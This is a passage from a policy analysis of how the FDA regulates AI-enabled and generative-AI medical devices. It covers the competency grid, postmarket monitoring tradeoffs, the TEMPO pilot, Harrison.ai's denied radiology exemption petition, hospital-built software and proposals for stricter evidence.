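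Other companies have received breakthrough designation, which is not permission to sell a device. According to MedTech Dive, they include Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, whose tools interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, and Modella AI, whose tool analyzes pathology images and clinical data. Harrison.ai, which also develops software that drafts radiology reports, announced the designation in November 2026 (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

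Generative AI can also reach patients without FDA authorization. Limbic, whose voice agent provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone, is in an FDA pilot that exempts companies from premarket requirements while they collect data. Dexcom added generative wellness advice to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said the feature needed no submission.

### Objections to the grid and the benchmarks

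The FDA received more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and device companies all commented.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and expect confusion among regulators. States license doctors in the US, so a federal exam for software that does a doctor's job can look like a medical license. This objection arises more from comparing the software to doctors than from testing it. The law already defines software that diagnoses or treats disease as a device, even if doctors used to do that work, and the FDA can ask for evidence that a device is safe and effective.

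Fitting the tests into the existing routes to market is a harder legal question. A 510(k) requires a device to be equivalent to its predicate, and a passing score on ten elements does not show that. Covington points out that the FDA has not linked the grid to Classes I, II and III, or specified how much evidence each part would require. The grid also does not help a developer decide whether its software is a device.

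The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two scales in its letter to the FDA, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants the agency to use them only to decide on evidence and risk controls and to leave classification to the existing rules. This seems the better reading of the law, and it would require little change from the FDA, since the agency already describes the grid as a way to scale evidence.

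The Chamber also objects that the FDA gives no clear test for when information becomes a direction to act. Two companies could classify the same product differently, and a small change in wording could greatly change the regulatory burden. Companies would then design their products around the boundary. The FDA answers that directiveness is a continuum and that substance counts, which avoids a sharp cutoff but makes the result harder to predict. The Chamber requests worked examples from several specialties, which would help with both problems.

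The Chamber argues that software should not be considered riskier just because patients use it. A tool that collects questions for a future appointment is much safer than one that recommends changing a dose today. The Chamber is right, but the FDA's concern still applies to the dosing tool, because a patient is less likely than a nurse to notice a wrong recommendation.

Critics doubt that a high benchmark score is good evidence of how a device will perform in patient care. The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it implies a general ability that no test has shown, and prefers tests of specific tasks under the intended conditions of use. The FDA's approach is not very different, since the agency would choose what to test according to the device's purpose and then require clinical confirmation. But first-phase results are inexpensive to produce and easy to advertise, and the public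 may take a pass as proof of medical skill long before anyone has studied the device in patients.

Innolitics sees an advantage in a common exam for all companies, because reviewers could compare scores across submissions. But companies would have a strong reason to train for it, so the FDA or an independent body would have to keep replacing the questions.

The third complaint is cost. Innolitics warns that the cost of gathering evidence before sale can bankrupt a company, and favors a proposal to accept more uncertainty at that stage in return for closer monitoring afterward. The FDA replies that testing would be proportionate to risk and that some devices would need no prospective study. But it has not said how much evidence each position on the grid would require, so companies cannot yet estimate the cost.

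*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care provider groups urged the FDA in October 2026 to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products. Lighter testing before sale would leave hospitals with more to check, and few have the staff to run thousands of simulated conversations.

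Heavy testing could also keep companies out of the regulated market. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are building administrative tools and other products that avoid device rules until the FDA explains what it wants. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. The FDA's grid does not cover products that the agency does not treat as devices, so the maker of a general chatbot does not have to pass these tests, even though people can ask the chatbot about their insulin. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots however companies market them.

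Some of these disagreements predate the paper. In January 2025, after the first advisory committee meeting on generative AI, the trade group AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

### The planned guidance

The FDA plans to issue draft guidance on generative AI devices in fiscal 2027, which ends on September 30, 2027. Covington warned in August that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance documents followed years later.

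The FDA may set standards for generative AI devices through individual decisions before its guidance is ready. It authorized devices with predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, before there was a law or guidance on them. Similarly, a De Novo decision on software that drafts radiology reports could set the special controls for later products of that type.

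## Should the rules on evidence and research be changed?

Most proposals for changing the FDA's rules would let AI software reach patients with less evidence or less review, and would depend on data collected afterward. Advocates of stricter testing want more evidence or review beforehand. Either change would affect researchers as well as companies, because a study of a legally marketed device used as labeled needs no investigational device exemption (IDE), but a study of an unauthorized device may need one.

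### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterward

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asked whether it could sometimes accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterward. Under the options listed in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), makers could periodically rerun benchmark tests, have clinicians review samples of the output, and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asked how to divide this work among makers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies.

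The best argument for the trade is that no affordable test before sale can cover everything patients might say to a chatbot, whereas real use produces those cases quickly. Suppose 1 in 200 of a chatbot's conversations contains dangerous advice. A test of 300 conversations before sale has a 22% chance of missing all of them. If the chatbot then holds 1,000 conversations a day and clinicians read 50 of them, they have a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous one within 12 days. By then, however, about 60 patients will have received dangerous advice.

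The example works because a clinician can recognize bad advice by reading it. By contrast, a cancer that software misses looks like a normal scan until the patient falls ill, and one hospital might need nearly three years of mammograms to measure its software's sensitivity. The trade is therefore much easier to defend for a chatbot with close human review than for software that detects rare diseases.

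It also requires the FDA to act on what the monitoring finds. Lenz points out that FDA guidance on premarket approval and De Novo requests already allows data collected after sale to settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Under current quality rules, a design change triggers new verification, but a generative device may get worse without any design change.

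In its comments on the discussion paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that an overly strict or overly loose framework could delay patients' access to useful products and discourage investment. Health care provider groups wanted developers to be accountable for their products' performance. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be. She believes vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well but says this is "not always happening".

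The main groups had already disagreed about monitoring in 2025, when the FDA asked how to measure performance in real use. According to MedTech Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. Industry groups said the quality-system rules were already sufficient, as RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports. Hospitals took a middle position. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* suggested that manufacturers' duties range from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, depending on the device's class.

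The 2025 request did not offer less testing before sale in return for monitoring, so patients who asked for better reporting at the time have not endorsed that trade. The companies' position is a bigger problem, because if makers accept lighter testing but resist new monitoring duties, the FDA would lose evidence from testing and get little monitoring in return.

Earlier authorization would let research teams study a device in live care sooner without an IDE, as long as they followed the label. However, a company already selling its product has less reason to pay for a trial that might produce unfavorable results. The FDA could reduce this problem by making authorization conditional on a staggered launch, in which hospitals receive the software on randomly assigned dates. Hospitals still waiting would serve as the comparison group.

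### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already letting a few products reach patients while their makers gather data, through the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot it announced on December 5, 2025. The pilot is tied to ACCESS, a Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services program that pays for technology-supported care of chronic conditions. According to the FDA, these include certain heart, kidney and metabolic diseases, muscle and joint problems, and behavioral health conditions.

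A maker can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements when ACCESS providers use its device, in return for collecting data on the device's performance and sharing them with the agency. According to Mondaq's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program For Chronic Condition Devices*, these requirements can include premarket authorization, the investigational device exemption (IDE) rules, and the FDA's regulations on informed consent and institutional review boards. The FDA decides with each participant when this is appropriate, so some makers may still have to meet some of the requirements.

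ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* reports that the FDA expects to admit up to about ten US manufacturers in each clinical area to TEMPO and will exclude devices with a potential for serious risk. The agency has not specified how much evidence a manufacturer needs to be admitted. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*, most providers and suppliers enrolled in Medicare Part B, which covers outpatient services, can join ACCESS, but suppliers of laboratory services and durable medical equipment cannot.

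The FDA announced the first participant on July 22, 2026, and is still considering others. Limbic, which makes the AI voice agent for cognitive behavioral therapy, is one of the participants. The pilot appears to have no published results yet, which is unsurprising after less than five months.

TEMPO suits products that people use at home for months, because archived data show little about whether patients keep using an app or feel better. It also limits potential harm by excluding serious-risk devices and admitting only a few manufacturers. Without a program like this, a company might sell a similar product as a wellness tool, and the FDA would get no data.

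The main weakness is that data from users alone cannot show that a device works. Suppose a clinic enrolls people on a day when their systolic blood pressure reads 150, although their usual level is 142. Their next reading will probably be about eight points lower even if the device does nothing. Makers can avoid this error only by also following similar patients who don't use the device, ideally with patients assigned to the two groups at random.

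Consent is a second concern. If the FDA does not enforce its consent rules for a device, patients might use an unauthorized product without learning that nobody has established its benefits. ACCESS clinicians could tell them anyway, which would take very little effort.

A trial team benefits from the TEMPO pilot only if it works with a selected manufacturer and ACCESS providers. It could then randomize patients to care with or without the device, and might not need an investigational device exemption (IDE). A university would probably still require IRB review, because the Common Rule and its own policies apply separately from the FDA's regulations. The pilot doesn't change the requirements for a hospital that wants to test its own algorithm outside it.

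### Exempting some radiology software from review

On October 22, 2025, the radiology software company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt from 510(k) review some software that detects or diagnoses suspicious findings on scans or triages urgent cases. A company with FDA clearance for one detection or diagnosis product could have launched others without a new submission, but a company launching triage software would have needed an earlier clearance for triage software. The products would still have had to meet the FDA's quality rules and the special controls for their type.

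Harrison.ai says in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the US, and that the country could be short of as many as 42,000 radiologists by 2033. The company wants to sell software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once, as a radiologist does. Its nine FDA clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and head CT scans. At that rate, 100 findings would take about 70 clearances. This estimate is crude because one submission can cover several findings, but it shows why a system built around single products is poorly suited to this kind of software.

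The American College of Radiology (ACR) reported its members' concerns and listed ten conditions to apply if the FDA granted the petition, but it did not recommend granting or denying it. The most important of these conditions would have changed the proposal as follows.

| Harrison.ai's proposal | The ACR's condition |
|---|---|
| One earlier clearance qualifies a company for several device types | The earlier clearance must be for the same type, a similar kind of scan and comparable technology |
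| The maker writes its own monitoring plan | The product must work with an independent national registry, and only hospitals that join the registry may receive it |
| Users can open the instructions inside the software | The public can also read a summary of the device, its monitoring plan and the results |
| The maker selects the product code that makes it eligible | The FDA checks the code when the maker lists the device |

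The first condition is meant to stop a company from getting a simple product cleared only to qualify for the exemption, then launching a much more complex one. Under the ACR's version, clearance of a detector for chest X-rays would not let a company skip review of one for chest CT, which produces three-dimensional images.

The demand for public summaries also matters to researchers, because products exempt from 510(k) review would no longer have a 510(k) summary. These summaries are the main public source on a device's performance, and the audits of AI devices relied on them. The registry condition would also benefit the ACR, which runs the Assess-AI registry and named it as an example.

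The American College of Radiology explained that MAUDE, the FDA's existing database, could not replace review because radiologists who disagree with the software usually record their own conclusion and move on. Stopping to report the disagreement would interrupt their work.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition outright. It argued that a company's success with mammograms does not show that it can detect lung nodules, because the patients, images and types of failure all differ. It preferred to make predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) mandatory and to let radiologists as well as vendors report performance problems directly to the FDA.

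The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* (Carey) reports that most of the more than 45 comments had opposed it. The agency reasoned that clearance shows a product matches its predicate but doesn't show that the company will develop its next product well. It also objected that the petition gave it no way to evaluate each maker's monitoring plan. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) adds that the agency concluded it could not legally grant the exemption.

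One of the FDA's criteria for exemption is that users can readily detect a harmful change in the device before it causes injury, or that such changes would not materially increase risk. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would notice errors because they look at the same images. The FDA answered that a doctor looking at a screening mammogram often cannot tell a correct mark from a false one without a biopsy. The FDA's argument is stronger, especially for cancers that the software and the doctor may both miss.

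Over several years, the FDA put every 510(k) submission under one product code for this kind of software on hold, at least partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had a cleared product. The FDA cites this as evidence that experienced companies still make mistakes, while Harrison.ai cites it as evidence that the agency's expectations are unreasonable. The statistic does not show how strict the tests should be, but it does weaken the petition's central premise, because on either reading, an earlier clearance had not taught these companies to meet the standard.

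The FDA suggested predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) as a partial substitute, but their limits make them a poor fit for a company hoping to add dozens of new findings.

Harrison.ai now wants the FDA to accept standalone tests instead of reader studies, give more weight to foreign data, and count time saved as a clinical benefit. The ACR made a similar suggestion about reader studies, provided that only people qualified to read scans unaided use the software. But the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed that qualified readers can still be swayed by the software. Reader studies have limits too, since one made the old mammography software look better than it proved in practice. Dropping them would be a smaller loss if companies had to study their software in live care instead.

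If the petition had succeeded, researchers could probably have studied many more products in ordinary care without an IDE, because the products would have been legally on sale. They would also have known less about each product when they started. The FDA denied the petition, so a team that wants radiologists to act on the output of an uncleared detector still needs IRB approval and usually a risk determination.

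### Software that hospitals build

Hospitals use a lot of software the FDA has never reviewed, and nobody has a complete list. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of the US hospitals they surveyed used predictive models, mostly from the supplier of their electronic records. Of those using models, 61% had checked their accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias. The survey covered 2023, so use has probably grown.

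According to Medical Economics, the report of a 2024 summit held by the medical journal *JAMA* found that nearly 90% of US health systems use some form of AI, and that most tools enter practice with minimal testing and almost no evaluation afterward. Stricter FDA rules for devices would not cover many of these tools, such as programs for writing notes, scheduling patients or handling insurers' prior authorizations, because they are not medical devices.

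Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress should write a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. He thought the law should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan.

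There are good reasons to regulate software differently when an academic center builds it for its own patients. The center can check a model against its own records, correct it when scanners or patients change, and switch it off without waiting for a vendor. It has no sales to cover the cost of a 510(k) submission, and it built the model using data from the same patients it serves. Current policy fits these centers poorly, since doctors who build software for their own practice are sometimes not treated as manufacturers but may be once other physicians use it.

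The main objection to separate rules for universities is that a wrong result harms a patient equally whoever wrote the code. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* recommends a unified approach for record vendors, AI companies and researchers. The university objects that vendors can already install AI tools in hospitals with minimal oversight while startups face the device rules. Separate rules for universities would add another exception, which companies might try to use by developing products jointly with a medical center.

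Guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI advises hospitals to validate models on local patients before use and monitor them afterward. According to OR Manager (2025), legal scholars at Harvard and Boston University warn in *JAMA* that many hospitals may lack the capacity to do this. Large academic centers are the most likely to manage it. That supports Gottlieb's decision to limit his proposal to them, but it also means that his framework should not extend to other hospitals that copy the software.

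The framework could matter more to a research team at a medical center than any of the other proposals would. The team now has to classify its own algorithm under Part 812, and a doctor who starts a study takes on the duties of a company sponsor. Congress could replace those duties with local review and public reporting of results. But if the new law covered only routine use, a hospital might find it easier to adopt an algorithm than to test it in a trial. That would discourage the studies that could show whether the algorithm helps.

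MIT researchers made a more modest proposal in a *Lancet Digital Health* viewpoint: a public registry of decision-support tools. The registry would not require proof that a tool works, and its entries would need constant updating, but it would make unreviewed software visible. If it recorded versions and settings, a hospital that found a fault could warn others running the same tool, as the University of Michigan could have done with its sepsis alert in 2020. A trial team could find enough hospitals with the same version to study rare diseases and check whether its comparison hospitals already used similar software. These benefits would justify requiring a short entry, but probably not a long one.

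### The case for stricter evidence

In *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit think tank, argues for more evidence before devices are sold. It opposed Harrison.ai's petition because accuracy on archived scans does not show that patients benefit, and because software can perform differently with new equipment or patients. It also rejected routine testing after sale as a safeguard because too many patients could be harmed before anyone noticed a problem.

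If the FDA went ahead with exemptions anyway, the center wanted companies to validate their software at several sites and report results for different groups of patients. Tools that guide clinical decisions would also have needed prospective evidence of outcomes that matter to patients. Exempt products would then have needed more evidence than the FDA now requires for most products it reviews, so the center's argument is also a criticism of the 510(k) standard.

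The center's best example is the history of mammography software. A required prospective comparison might have shown how little the software improved screening before insurers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Abulibdeh and colleagues found few trials with patient-centered outcomes, which suggests that today's record is not much better.

The main objection is cost, which depends heavily on the outcome the trial measures. The table uses illustrative rates to give approximate sizes for a trial that randomizes individual patients to two equal groups and has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

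| Outcome | Usual care | With the software | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient completes recommended follow-up | 60% | 70% | 700 |
| Treatment fails within two weeks | 2.0% | 1.5% | 22,000 |
| Patient dies | 0.5% | 0.4% | 140,000 |

Requiring every product to reduce deaths would stop most companies from selling anything, and the software would often be out of date before the trial ended. A small company could meet the requirement in the first row. Completed follow-up shows whether the software changed anyone's care, which a test on archived scans cannot show, but it does not establish that patients' health improved.

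A sensible stricter rule would require a live study where the main uncertainty is how clinicians or patients will respond, and accept archived data where the output is easy to check, such as an organ outline. The FDA could apply part of this rule without Congress by including a clinical study in the special controls when it authorizes a new device type through De Novo. Makers of later products of that type would face the same requirement. Applying the rule to every 510(k) product would probably need a new law, because the current standard requires only that a device match its predicate.

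Stricter evidence rules would also bring more work under Part 812. Companies would have to fund studies in which the software's output affects care. Hospitals would be asked to enroll patients far more often, and IRBs that now mostly review research on archived scans would have to evaluate these studies. If Congress or the FDA raised the standard without making such trials easier to start, there would probably be fewer products and only slightly more evidence.
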